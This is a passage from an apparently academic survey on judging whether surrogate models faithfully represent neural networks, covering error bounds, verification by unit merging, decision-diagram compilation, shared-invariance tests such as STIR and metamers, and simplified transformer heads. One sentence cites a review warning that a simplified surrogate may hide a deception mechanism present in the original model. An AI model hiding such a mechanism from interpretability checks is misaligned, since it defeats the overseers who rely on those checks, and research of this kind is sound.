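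Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, reduced this growth by removing impossible branches, and everything below them, as soon as they appear. Standard solvers can quickly check whether a branch is possible because its conditions are linear inequalities. Schlüter tried this on a network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The network has 40 hidden ReLUs, so a tree that splits at each one would have 2⁴⁰ branches, about a trillion. The pruned tree for men had 81,803 nodes and the one for women had 10,789. Subtracting one from the other gave a tree of 808,713 nodes that contains every case in which changing only the recorded sex changes the prediction.

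No sample of census records could support such a statement. But it holds only inside a stated region, and Schlüter's excludes anyone more than one standard deviation from the average on any numeric feature. The trees are also far too large to read, so Schlüter studies them through plots that vary two features and fix the rest. An exact surrogate of this size can be queried by computer, but it is of little use to a person who wants to reason with g directly.

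### Replacing curved activations

Networks with smooth activations, such as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions, have no flat pieces to list, but each curve can be replaced with a chain of straight lines while keeping all the weights. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, call the result a linear approximation neural network (LANN). For each unit, they start with the line that touches the curve at zero, then add tangent lines where these reduce the average error most, until the error on the training data is small enough. They want to measure a network's complexity by the number of straight pieces its approximation needs. They decided against training a surrogate on the network's outputs because two functions can agree on all the training points and differ elsewhere.

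The replacement makes a small error at every unit, and later layers can enlarge it. To bound the total, compare one layer of f with the same layer of g, and let

- e_old be the largest gap between matching units in the previous layer,
- ‖W‖ be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit,
- L be the steepest slope of the activation,
- δ be the largest gap between the activation and its replacement.

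The weighted sums that enter this layer differ by at most ‖W‖ e_old. Passing both through the true activation stretches the gap by a factor of at most L, and exchanging the activation for its replacement in g adds at most δ. So

e_new ≤ L‖W‖ e_old + δ

Dong and colleagues split the error in the same way for a network of two layers.

As an example, suppose both networks have three hidden layers, with δ = 0.01, L = 1 (the value for tanh) and ‖W‖ = 2 in every layer. Both networks receive the same input, so the gap after the first hidden layer is at most 0.01. After the second it is at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, and after the third 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07. The output layer has no activation, so it just doubles the bound to 0.14. Every input with g(x) ≥ c + 0.14 therefore satisfies f(x) ≥ c.

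The result is very sensitive to slope and depth. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, and with L = 1/4 the same calculation gives 0.035. With tanh and ten hidden layers it gives 20.46, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. The actual error may be much smaller, since the formula assumes all units' errors add up in the worst possible way.

Hu and colleagues avoid this pessimism by using the average error and average slope in each layer. Their rule otherwise has the same form, and it assumes that the error arriving at a layer is independent of the layer's input. This is a sensible way to measure complexity, but the inclusions require a bound on the largest error, which an average does not give. In the two-bump example, the average gap between f and g is 0.05, while the largest is 0.6.

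Dong and colleagues come closer to a guarantee because they add each new line where the gap between the curve and its replacement is largest, which controls δ directly. On a collection of clothing images, a sigmoid network was 88.44% accurate, and its replacement was 88.13% accurate with three straight pieces per activation and 88.51% with five. But two networks with equal accuracy may classify different images correctly, and Dong and colleagues do not report the largest gap between the networks' outputs, which their definition of an explanation uses.

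### Merging units so that the output can only rise

A uniform error treats gaps above and below f alike. Tracking their direction makes it possible to build a smaller network whose output is never below f's, as Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz did in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020).

Two units in the same layer can be merged if a higher value in either can only raise the network's output. The merged unit gets the larger of the two biases, the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection, and the sum of their outgoing weights. As long as the incoming values are not negative, which is true of ReLU outputs, the merged unit's value is at least as high as that of either original, so merging can't lower the network's output. Using the smaller biases and weights instead gives a network whose output is never higher than the original's. Because a unit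 may raise the output along one path and lower it along another, Elboher and colleagues first split each unit into as many as four copies that each affect the output in only one direction, which makes the network larger before any units are merged.

The two-bump network has two units with the coefficient +1.2, one that switches on at x = 4 and one at x = 5. Merging them upwards gives a single unit that switches on at 4 with the coefficient 2.4:

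o(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + 2.4 ReLU(x − 4) − 2.4 ReLU(x − 4.5)

This function keeps the tall bump, then rises from 0 at x = 4 to 1.2 at x = 4.5 and stays there. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts [0.5, 1.5] and everything from about 4.208 to 6. Merging the same two units downwards gives a lower bound that accepts only [0.5, 1.5]. Together, the two bounds prove that f accepts all of [0.5, 1.5] and can accept other inputs only between about 4.208 and 6.

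The upper bound approximates f less closely than g does, with a maximum error of 1.2 instead of 0.6. It still proves more than g's uniform error did, because its error is zero between the bumps, where it rules out inputs.

Elboher and colleagues use such networks to prove that an output never exceeds some limit. If the proof succeeds for the upper bound o, it also holds for f. If it fails, the proof program returns an input where o exceeds the limit, and one checks whether f does too. At x = 5.5, for example, o is 1.2 but f is 0, so this is a false alarm. The program then undoes some of the merging and tries again. In the worst case, it ends with the original network and saves no work. The bound is useful for proofs, but a person who took o for a description of f would wrongly conclude that f accepts every input from 4.208 up.

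### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, and each unit also outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its weighted sum reaches zero, the network computes a logical function. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

A or B has to be 1 if C is 0, and both have to be 1 if C is 1. One can draw this rule as an ordered binary decision diagram, which tests one input at a time in a fixed order and merges parts that lead to the same results. Translating a network into such a diagram is called compiling it. Compiling even one unit can take time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but once the diagram exists, many otherwise hard questions become easy. A computer can count exactly how many inputs the network accepts, for instance,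 in time proportional to the diagram's size.

Shi and colleagues used a related, more compact kind of diagram to compare two networks that tell a handwritten 1 from a 2 in images of 256 black or white pixels. The networks had the same architecture and similar accuracy, 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, however, altering the first network's answer took 11.77 pixel changes, and altering the second's took only 3.62. Nearly all of those images are noise, so a supporter of data-based fidelity would dismiss them. On test images the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, so the first network was still more robust, but by a smaller margin.

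The diagrams are exact surrogates for the binary networks, but not for the networks that Shi and colleagues trained. Step activations make training hard, so the team trained with sigmoids and replaced them with steps afterwards. A guarantee about a diagram does not apply to the sigmoid network without a separate bound on the difference between the sigmoid and binary networks.

### Small networks beside a large one

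In a paper published in January 2026, Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, accept that a large network will not compile and try to make most of its positive decisions verifiable anyway. They combine several small networks, which they call approximation networks, with one large network by taking the maximum:

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, x_nn)

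Here x₁ to xₙ are the outputs of the small networks and x_nn is the output of the large one. If any small network outputs 1, the combined model outputs 1, regardless of x_nn. Otherwise, it outputs x_nn. The hope is that many decisions are simple enough for a small network, and that a small network can be compiled into a binary decision diagram.

They first measured how long it takes to compile binary networks with one hidden layer. In one series they fixed the hidden layer at 10 units and varied the number of inputs, and in the other they fixed the inputs at 15 and varied the number of hidden units.

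| Size of the part that varies | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, varying the inputs | 0.018 | 0.18 | 3.54 | 102.5 | 2,693 |
| Seconds, varying the hidden units | 0.80 | 3.39 | 18.40 | 115.3 | 956.8 |

The time grows 26-fold between 20 and 25 inputs, so each extra input nearly doubles it. At that rate, 29 inputs would take about ten hours.

The maximum guarantees that y ≥ xᵢ on every input, so each xᵢ is a lower bound, and the combined model accepts every input that a small network accepts. This follows from the architecture and needs no separate proof. There is no matching upper bound. The combined model rejects an input only if the large network also rejects it, and no diagram covers the large network. Brassart and Simon say that they address only positive decisions and are still working on extending the method to negative ones.

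### Which properties pass through the maximum

Brassart and Simon argue that if a small network has a formal property, such as fairness, monotonicity or robustness, the combined model also has it on every input the small network accepts. They derive this from y ≥ xᵢ, but that inequality only transfers statements that an answer is positive or stays positive.

Robustness of a positive decision does transfer to the combined model. If the small network accepts an input and everything within a certain distance of it, the combined model accepts all of those inputs. Likewise, if the small network ignores gender and accepts an applicant, it and the combined model would both accept the same applicant with a different gender recorded.

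A fair small network does not guarantee that the combined model is fair. Suppose a small network approves loans for everyone with an income of at least 60, in thousands of dollars, and the large network also approves men with an income of at least 50. The small network is fair, since every decision it covers is independent of gender, but the combined model still approves a man with an income of 55 and rejects a woman with the same income. Brassart and Simon state that this would be prevented if the small networks covered all positive cases, but in their experiments the small networks rarely come close to doing so.

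The same holds for monotonicity. Suppose that raising an applicant's income never changes a small network's decision from accept to reject. Then an applicant it accepts cannot lose the loan by earning more, but an applicant accepted only by the large network could.

Safety properties are the hardest to guarantee, because they usually state that a model never accepts certain inputs. Even if a small network provably rejects every dangerous input, the combined model could still accept one through the large network. Ruling that out requires a proof for every network in the maximum, including the one too large to compile. Brassart and Simon say decision diagrams can be used to check that a system never enters an unsafe state, but their architecture does not allow this check for the combined model when unsafe states correspond to positive answers.

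### How much the small networks cover

Brassart and Simon chose their training method using Diabetes, a medical data set, with three small networks and one large one. They trained the small networks either before the large one or together with it. During training, they passed corrections back through the maximum either to all the networks or only to the one with the highest output. Their main measure, relative coverage, is the share of the combined model's positive predictions that a small network also makes. They compute it from the two models' success on truly positive cases, so false acceptances don't affect it.

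| Order of training | Corrections go to | Relative coverage | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks first | All networks | 89% | 73% |
| Small networks first | Highest output only | 100% | 70% |
| All together | All networks | 89% | 73% |
| All together | Highest output only | 34% | 71% |

Coverage is 100% in the second row because the large network identified no positive cases in those runs, and the small networks therefore covered everything by default. Removing the large network would also give full coverage, so a coverage figure means little without the accuracy beside it.

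Brassart and Simon preferred to send corrections to all networks and to train the small ones first, because the small networks then made fewer false acceptances (a reported 27%, against 34% when they trained all the networks together). The large network cannot reverse a small network's false acceptance, so Brassart and Simon made false acceptances count p times as much as false rejections in training. A value of p = 2 worked well. With p = 25, the combined model rejected nearly everything and correctly accepted only 2% of positive cases.

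Brassart and Simon then compared the combined model with an ordinary network on four data sets, after converting every feature to 0s and 1s. The data sets include Compas (records of criminal defendants), Titanic (the ship's passengers) and Adult (the census data that Schlüter also used). The F1 scores and the shares of negative cases correctly rejected come from runs with p = 2 and three small networks. Coverage was measured in separate runs with p = 1.2.

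| Data set | Binary inputs | F1, ordinary | F1, combined | Negatives rejected, ordinary | Negatives rejected, combined | Coverage, one small network | Coverage, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 18 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 71% | 65% | 75% | 87% |
| Diabetes | 29 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 76% | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Titanic | 16 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 85% | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Adult | 113 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 78% | 66% | 94% | 97% |

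The main claim is that the method allows formal analysis of over 94% of decisions without sacrificing accuracy. Both parts of this claim need qualifying. The F1 scores are close, but on every data set the combined model correctly rejected fewer negative cases, by 6 to 12 percentage points, and correctly accepted more positive ones. This is expected because the combined model takes a maximum, which can add acceptances but never remove them. The trade-off might be tolerable for loans, but probably not for a system that decides who may enter a building.

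The 94% is also a share of positive predictions, not of all decisions. The scores on Adult imply that positive and negative cases were about equally common in the test data. With one small network, the combined model found 88% of the positive cases, and 77% of its positive predictions were right, so it predicted positive for about 57% of all cases. The other 43% were negative predictions, which no small network can verify. Brassart and Simon count it as an advantage that the system flags the decisions it cannot verify, but on these figures it would flag at least four in ten.

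Verifying a small network's decisions requires compiling the network into a diagram, and Brassart and Simon give no compilation times for the small networks they trained. They measured compilation only up to 25 inputs, while Diabetes has 29 and Adult has 113. If compilation time kept growing at the rate they measured, no computer could compile a network with 113 inputs in a practical amount of time. Real networks may be easier to compile. Shi and colleagues compiled networks with 256 inputs in which each unit took input from only a few pixels, and they compiled single units with 256 inputs by rounding the weights to two digits. Until someone compiles the networks trained on Adult, though, the 94% is best read as the share of positive predictions that could be verified if compilation succeeded.

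Finally, the method trains a new combined model instead of explaining an existing network, and the guarantees hold for that new model. One could train the small networks separately and attach them to a network f that is already in use, but max(x₁, …, xₙ, f) equals f only if no small network ever exceeds f. Otherwise the attachment changes some of f's rejections into acceptances. To ensure that f is unchanged, one would have to prove xᵢ ≤ f on every input. The maximum was supposed to provide this lower bound without a proof, and proving it would involve the large network. Brassart and Simon suggest distilling existing networks into small verifiable ones as future work. Distillation alone would establish agreement only on data, so the inequality would still need a proof.

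## The view that a surrogate must ignore what the original ignores

A proof that covers every input takes a lot of computation, and a test on data can miss a rare region. The third view is that we should compare which changes to an input each network ignores. Suppose f labels a photograph "cow" whether the cow stands on grass or on snow. A surrogate g that relies on the grass may still match f on ordinary farm photographs, but anyone who studies g will wrongly conclude that f uses the grass. Conversely, if g ignores the background and f doesn't, studying g won't reveal that f uses it.

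An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's output, or the activity of a chosen layer, the same. The inputs reachable from x by such changes make up the preimage of the output at x, so comparing invariances means comparing preimages. Supporters of this view usually search for inputs that produce the same response as x in one network but look nothing like x, and often nothing like the data, and then run them through the other network.

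### A two-way test by search

The test has five steps:

1. Take an input x from the data.
2. Search for a very different input x′ that g treats the same as x, for example by starting from random noise and adjusting it until g(x′) is close to g(x).
3. Run x and x′ through f and record whether f also treats them the same.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and report the share of pairs on which f agrees.
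5. Swap the roles, so that the search runs on f and the check on g.

Whoever runs the test has to decide in advance what "the same" means. It could mean the same class, scores within some tolerance, or similar activity in a layer.

In the two-bump example, "the same" means the same decision at the threshold of 0.5, and the search starts from x = 1, which both networks accept. When the search runs on g, the surrogate passes fully, because f accepts everything that g accepts. When the search runs on f and draws evenly from what f accepts, about 14% of the draws land in the narrow interval around 4.5, which g rejects.

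The search helps because it concentrates the test on accepted inputs. Thirty uniform draws from the set that f accepts have about a 1% chance of missing the second bump, compared with 43% for thirty uniform draws from the whole range. Finding a way to draw from the accepted set is easy here but hard for a large network.

A search on g can also find the second bump if it starts from a rejected input such as x = 3, because g outputs 0 at both 3 and 4.5. But a uniform random draw from the rejected set lands in the narrow interval only once in 30 tries on average.

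When the test compares scores, the tolerance should allow for the surrogate's uniform error. If that error is at most ε, and g's scores for x and x′ differ by at most δ, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − f(x′)| ≤ 2ε + δ

A larger gap in f's scores proves that the uniform error exceeds ε. For the pair 3 and 4.5, δ is 0 and f's scores differ by 0.6, so the uniform error is at least 0.3, and it is actually 0.6. A single pair can therefore disprove a claimed bound, but passing the check on any number of pairs does not prove it.

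### STIR

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned this kind of test into a score called STIR, short for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. They compare the activity of a layer, usually the last hidden one, instead of the final answer. One network, m₁, serves as the reference. For each image x in a batch X, they start from random pixels and use gradient descent, a method of repeated small improvements, to reduce ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ until m₁ hardly distinguishes the two. This gives a second batch, X′. They then measure how similar the two batches are to the other network, m₂, and average over k repetitions:

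STIR(m₂ | m₁) = (1/k) Σ S(m₂(X), m₂(X′))

They use linear CKA as S. This standard similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when images that lie close together in one set of activities also lie close together in the other. For a surrogate, STIR(f | g) measures how fully f ignores what g ignores, and STIR(g | f) measures the reverse.

Researchers more often use CKA to compare two networks' responses to the same real images, m₁(X) and m₂(X). Nanda and colleagues argue that this can't reveal shared invariances, because an invariance concerns what happens when the input is changed, and a fixed set of observations contains no such changes. Ordinary CKA is also symmetric, whereas shared invariance depends on which network is the reference. A network with a constant output ignores everything any other network ignores, but a network whose output varies doesn't ignore everything the constant one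 does.

Checks in both directions are necessary. A constant surrogate passes every check on pairs found by searching f, and a surrogate that gives every input a different output passes every check in the other direction, because searching it finds no pairs.

The main experiment compared pairs of image networks that shared an 18-layer design but started from different random weights. All were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image in the way that most harms the network's answer, so that the network learns to ignore such alterations.

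| Pair of networks | CKA on real images | STIR | Same class on matched images | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary, two directions | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% | 0.09 and 0.06 |
| Both adversarially trained, two directions | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% | 0.10 and 0.08 |
| One of each, search on the adversarially trained one | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% | 0.07 |
| One of each, search on the ordinary one | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% | 0.05 |

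The two ordinary networks are nearly identical by ordinary CKA. Yet when one treats two images alike, the other often doesn't, and the two networks assign the matched images to the same class only about half the time or less. They share an architecture, a data set and a training procedure, so the random starting weights must determine much of what a network ignores. Adversarial training removes most of this difference, but only if it is the same kind for both networks. Three adversarial training methods that gave similar accuracy and resistance to attack produced networks that shared invariances only moderately, with scores around 0.5.

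Agreement in the mixed pair depends on the direction of the comparison. The ordinary network agrees on 56% of the images that the adversarially trained network does not distinguish from the originals. The adversarially trained network agrees on 14% of the images that the ordinary network does not distinguish from the originals, so it evidently responds to much of what the ordinary network ignores.

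For the worst-case column, the search looked for images that keep m₁'s activity fixed while changing m₂'s as much as possible. All the scores are close to zero, even for the pair that scored 0.93. Nanda and colleagues set this version aside as too pessimistic for comparing models, which is reasonable if every pair fails it. But the low scores also mean that a high average score offers no protection against someone looking for disagreements, so an auditor worried about attackers still needs the guarantees of the previous view.

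*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used STIR to follow image networks through fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. When the new task was also classification, CKA barely changed in the early layers, but those layers lost some of their old invariances and gained new ones. This suggests that a surrogate built before such fine-tuning would need a new test, even if the network's internal activity on real images looks much the same.

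### Networks that score alike and ignore different things

In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for neural networks. Starting from noise, they produced images or sounds that caused nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a natural image or sound. They kept a metamer only if its activity matched the original's far more closely than the activity of random natural examples matched each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the original.

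People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Two speech networks gave the same result when listeners chose from 793 words. Other networks generally couldn't recognise the late metamers of a standard network either, which matters more for surrogates. The metamers that people recognised best were also recognised best by other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those its task requires. Adversarial training removed some of them, since it made metamers more recognisable to people and to other networks.

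A good fit to the same data doesn't remove these differences. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, fitted 80 image networks from 15 architecture families to recordings of brain activity in eight people looking at photographs. For each of 600 combinations of photograph, brain area and person, they made one metamer per family, an image for which all the models in that family predicted nearly the same brain response as for the original photograph. They then measured how much the predictions changed, both within that family and in the others, on a scale where 1 is the average squared gap between predictions for two different photographs. The change was 0.09 within a family and 0.41 across families.

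The same experiment shows why a one-way score can mislead. Most of the asymmetry between families (91% by squared size) came from general tendencies, such as a family whose metamers transfer well to all the others, and only a small part was specific to a pair. A surrogate could therefore score well against f merely because f reacts weakly to most changes. Comparing the score with that of an unrelated network guards against this, as it does for distillation fidelity.

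Searches of this kind only approximate the preimage. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided the approximation by building a network that they could run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing anything. The first 1,000 numbers, z_s, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. To get another image with exactly the same scores, they kept z_s from one image, took z_n from another, and inverted the network F:

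x′ = F⁻¹(z_s from the first image, z_n from the second)

The result looked like the second image and had all 1,000 scores of the first. Almost any image could have almost any set of scores. The network performed about as well as two common designs, with an error of 29.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against their 28.7% and 30.4%. A gradient search on an ordinary 152-layer network found the same failure.

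In a second experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added to images of handwritten digits a single bright pixel whose position gave away the class. Three networks learned the training images with almost no errors. Without the pixel, an ordinary network got 74% of the images wrong and an invertible one got 57% wrong. A version of the invertible network trained with an extra penalty for leaving information about the class in z_n got 35% wrong. All three had performed alike on the training distribution, but they relied on the shape of the digit to very different degrees.

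This example is the strongest case for the third view. Let f be the ordinary network, and let g be a surrogate that classifies digits by their strokes. The two can agree on every image that contains the pixel. Yet the appealing explanation drawn from g, that the network recognises digits by their shape, is largely false of f. A search on f would find images with the right pixel and the wrong digit, which g would classify differently. Jacobsen and colleagues treat the network's insensitivity to shape as a defect because they compare it with human perception, but a surrogate is judged against f and so has to reproduce that insensitivity.

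### Simplified models away from the training data

A researcher who simplifies part of a network usually adds an invariance by hand. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested what this does when the inputs change. They worked with transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer's attention heads control how much information each position in a text receives from earlier positions. A head does this by comparing a list of numbers at the current position (the query) with one at each earlier position (the keys).

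They simplified heads in three ways:

- project the queries and keys onto the few directions in which they vary most,
- replace each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones,
- send all of a head's attention to the single highest-scoring position.

After a projection onto four directions, for instance, the simplified model's output can't depend on differences in any other direction. The projection is harmless only if f ignores those differences, and the training data may not be enough to tell whether it does.

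The first task was to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A two-layer network learned this from 200,000 strings and was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets too. A simplified version with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements seen in training, but diverged considerably on new ones. At nesting depths beyond the training range, the original closed about 75% of the brackets correctly, and a version with eight directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled. Someone who studied only the simplified versions would therefore have underestimated how well the network generalized.

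Sending all the attention to one position led to the opposite mistake. The simplified network was faithful on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. Since this simplification uses no data, the gap can't come from fitting the surrogate to a narrow sample. When the nesting is deep, the original spreads some attention over other brackets, and the simplification removes that attention.

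Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one head at a time. The simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest where the network had to be precise, as in repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that apparently does this copying cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The networks were still small, and each test simplified only one component, so these gaps may differ in size in large models.

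Work since then has mostly refined the method of testing. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, recommends shifts in the data that preserve the supposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. Removing the telltale pixel is one such shift. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes a circuit, a small part of a network that performs some task, from one version of the task and tests it on another. It counts a failure only if the shortfall is larger than the variation from drawing a different test set. This precaution is worthwhile because that variation reached about 122 percentage points for one version of the task. The full model scored hardly better there than an empty circuit, which left almost no gap against which to measure faithfulness.

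The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why this matters for safety. If researchers search a surrogate for a mechanism of deception and find none, the original may still have one in the part that the simplification ignores.

### Dependence on the search

Critics object that an inverted input reflects the search as much as the network. The standard recipe comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. To reconstruct an image from the activity Φ₀ that it produced in some layer, they minimise

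R(x) + C × ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

where Φ(x) is the layer's activity for a candidate image x. The term R is small for images that are smooth and have moderate pixel values, as photographs do, and C sets how much the match counts against this preference. They call the results natural pre-images. Many images can match Φ₀ equally well, and they show four different reconstructions from a single list of 1,000 output numbers.

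Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, argues that a search's starting point, preference for natural images and path determine which member of this large set it finds, so a match with Φ₀ doesn't reveal what the network extracted from the original image. Instead of searching, Shu traces a chosen feature backwards through the same computation that x went through, with corrections calibrated in advance. This may well be a better way to picture what a feature responds to in x, but it can't replace the two-way test because it doesn't produce other inputs that the network treats like x.

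The criticism does apply to any percentage the test reports. Suppose a search on the two-bump network starts at a random point between 0 and 6 and moves uphill until f accepts. Searches that start on the tall bump, which is two units wide, end in the wide accepted interval. Searches that start on the low bump, which is one unit wide, end in the narrow one. The rest start on flat ground and never move. A third of the successful searches therefore end where g rejects, and the test reports 33% disagreement instead of 14%.

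There is evidence of the same problem in real networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for invariances without gradients and found images much farther from the starting photograph than metamers. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. The near-total failure of metamers to transfer therefore probably exaggerates how peculiar each network's preimages are as a whole, because gradient searches seem to end up disproportionately in the peculiar parts.

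Those parts are still real. If g treats x and x′ alike and f doesn't, the networks disagree, regardless of how x′ was found. A failed pair is therefore evidence whatever the search method, but the strength of a pass depends on how thorough the search was. Some findings also hold across different searches. Nanda and colleagues found that scores were fairly stable across random starts, and Feather and colleagues found late-layer metamers hard to recognise under every search procedure they tried. Adding a preference for smooth images made them easier to recognise, but less so than adversarially training the network. When *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) required an image to match in several networks at once, the results became recognisable, as expected if the noise comes from invariances that the networks don't share.

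### Inputs that nobody will meet

The other objection is that the disagreements are real but don't matter. Mahendran and Vedaldi themselves describe image networks as "unspecified" outside the natural images they were trained on. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, generated images that were unlike any training data but that small classifiers accepted with almost complete confidence. If no camera will ever produce such an image, it seems perverse to reject a surrogate for handling it differently than the original does.

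I see no good answer to this objection when a network sits behind a fixed sensor and nobody is trying to fool it. Noise-like metamers are then weak evidence against a surrogate. But the objection fails when an attacker can supply strange inputs on purpose. It also fails when inputs outside the training distribution are ordinary, as many are. Friedman and colleagues used more deeply nested brackets and another programming language, and a deployed model would soon receive inputs like these.

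The third view also does not depend on strange inputs. The search for pairs that differ as much as possible can stay within the inputs that matter, such as grammatical sentences or valid loan applications.

### Preimages with a tolerance

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, search in this restricted way and also relax the demand for an exact match. In a real network, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same activity, so strict preimages would be almost empty. Huang and colleagues instead collect every valid input whose activity comes close to that of a chosen input x_q:

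{x in the set of valid inputs : D(f(x), f(x_q)) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the activity at one place in the network, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a tolerance (not the uniform error). They train a second network, the decoder, to generate inputs that fit a given activity. They then run each generated input through the original network and measure the distance, which keeps wrong inputs out of the set. The decoder may still miss whole groups of inputs. To check for this, they listed the possible inputs in one case study and constructed counterexamples by hand in others, all of which lay outside the set.

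Their simplest case is a small transformer that counts how often a target letter occurs in a string, with 99.5% accuracy. With ε at 10% of the size of the activity, they followed one input in which the letter "g" occurs three times. Early in the first layer, the matching inputs all had "g" as the target, but some contained it three times and others four. After the next processing step, only those with three remained. In the second layer, the matching inputs had various target letters, all occurring three times. By then the network had largely stopped distinguishing the letters and kept the count. Huang and colleagues confirmed this account by swapping activities between inputs and watching the answer change.

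A surrogate for this network should therefore distinguish three from four and treat "g" and "c" alike at the corresponding point. The two-way test can check this directly, using one decoder for f and another for g.

The main weakness of the comparison is the choice of tolerance, ε. Huang and colleagues vary ε until the matching inputs have something intelligible in common. That is sensible for forming hypotheses, which they then test, but in a comparison of f with g it would let the tester adjust ε until the two agree. It is safer to fix ε beforehand on a scale that means the same for both networks, such as that of Ono and colleagues, which divides by the typical gap between unrelated inputs.

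### What the injectivity of language models changes

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that language models almost surely give different prompts different internal states. A network that never maps two prompts to the same state has no invariances across prompts in the strict sense, so under this view there may seem to be nothing to compare.

The result has a practical use in the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the internal states at each of its positions. SIPIT starts with the first token (a word or piece of a word), tries candidates until one reproduces the observed state, then moves on to the next token. Because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, the work grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than exponentially. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking an average of 28 seconds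 each. It also worked on two larger models after heavy rounding of their weights, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The two-way test therefore needs a tolerance at this point in a language model. With exact matching, Step 2 can never succeed, so any two injective models pass in both directions with no pairs to check, however differently they behave.

The theorem doesn't establish whether a model uses a difference. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest final states in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. That is enough to tell the prompts apart, but later computation may or may not depend on the difference. In the letter-counting network, for example, a trace of the target letter survived in the second layer, although exchanging the letter hardly changed the activity there. Nikolaou and colleagues are right that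 the information is still present when a method fails to read the prompt from such a state. But a surrogate for the letter-counting network could drop the trace without losing anything the original uses for its answer.

The theorem also covers only sequences of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only under this restriction, and that an input generated to approximate a model's output need not resemble the original input at all. A search that freely adjusts the numbers that represent tokens, as searches on image models adjust pixels, can therefore find very different inputs that a language model treats the same.

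## The view that a surrogate must compute in the same way

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it by different steps. Exactly the same changes to the input then leave their outputs unchanged. On the fourth view, one is still a bad surrogate for the other, because explaining a network means describing its steps. This view is common in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run internally.

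Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this requirement explanatory faithfulness. An explanation meets it on some range of inputs if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activity in that layer. They distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, which only requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network.

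Their main reason is that a network's internal structure determines how it generalises to untested inputs, which we want to know. This is a good reason to examine that structure when g matches f only on tested inputs, but it does not apply when g equals f everywhere, because then both generalise identically. The steps each network computes then matter only if someone changes the network, for example by fine-tuning it, rounding its weights or editing an internal value.

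### Same function, different internals

*Not all solutions are created equal*, by Braun, Grant and Saxe, studies the simplest networks in which this happens. They have two layers of weights and no activation function, so the hidden layer holds W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden layer changes but the output stays the same:

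(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

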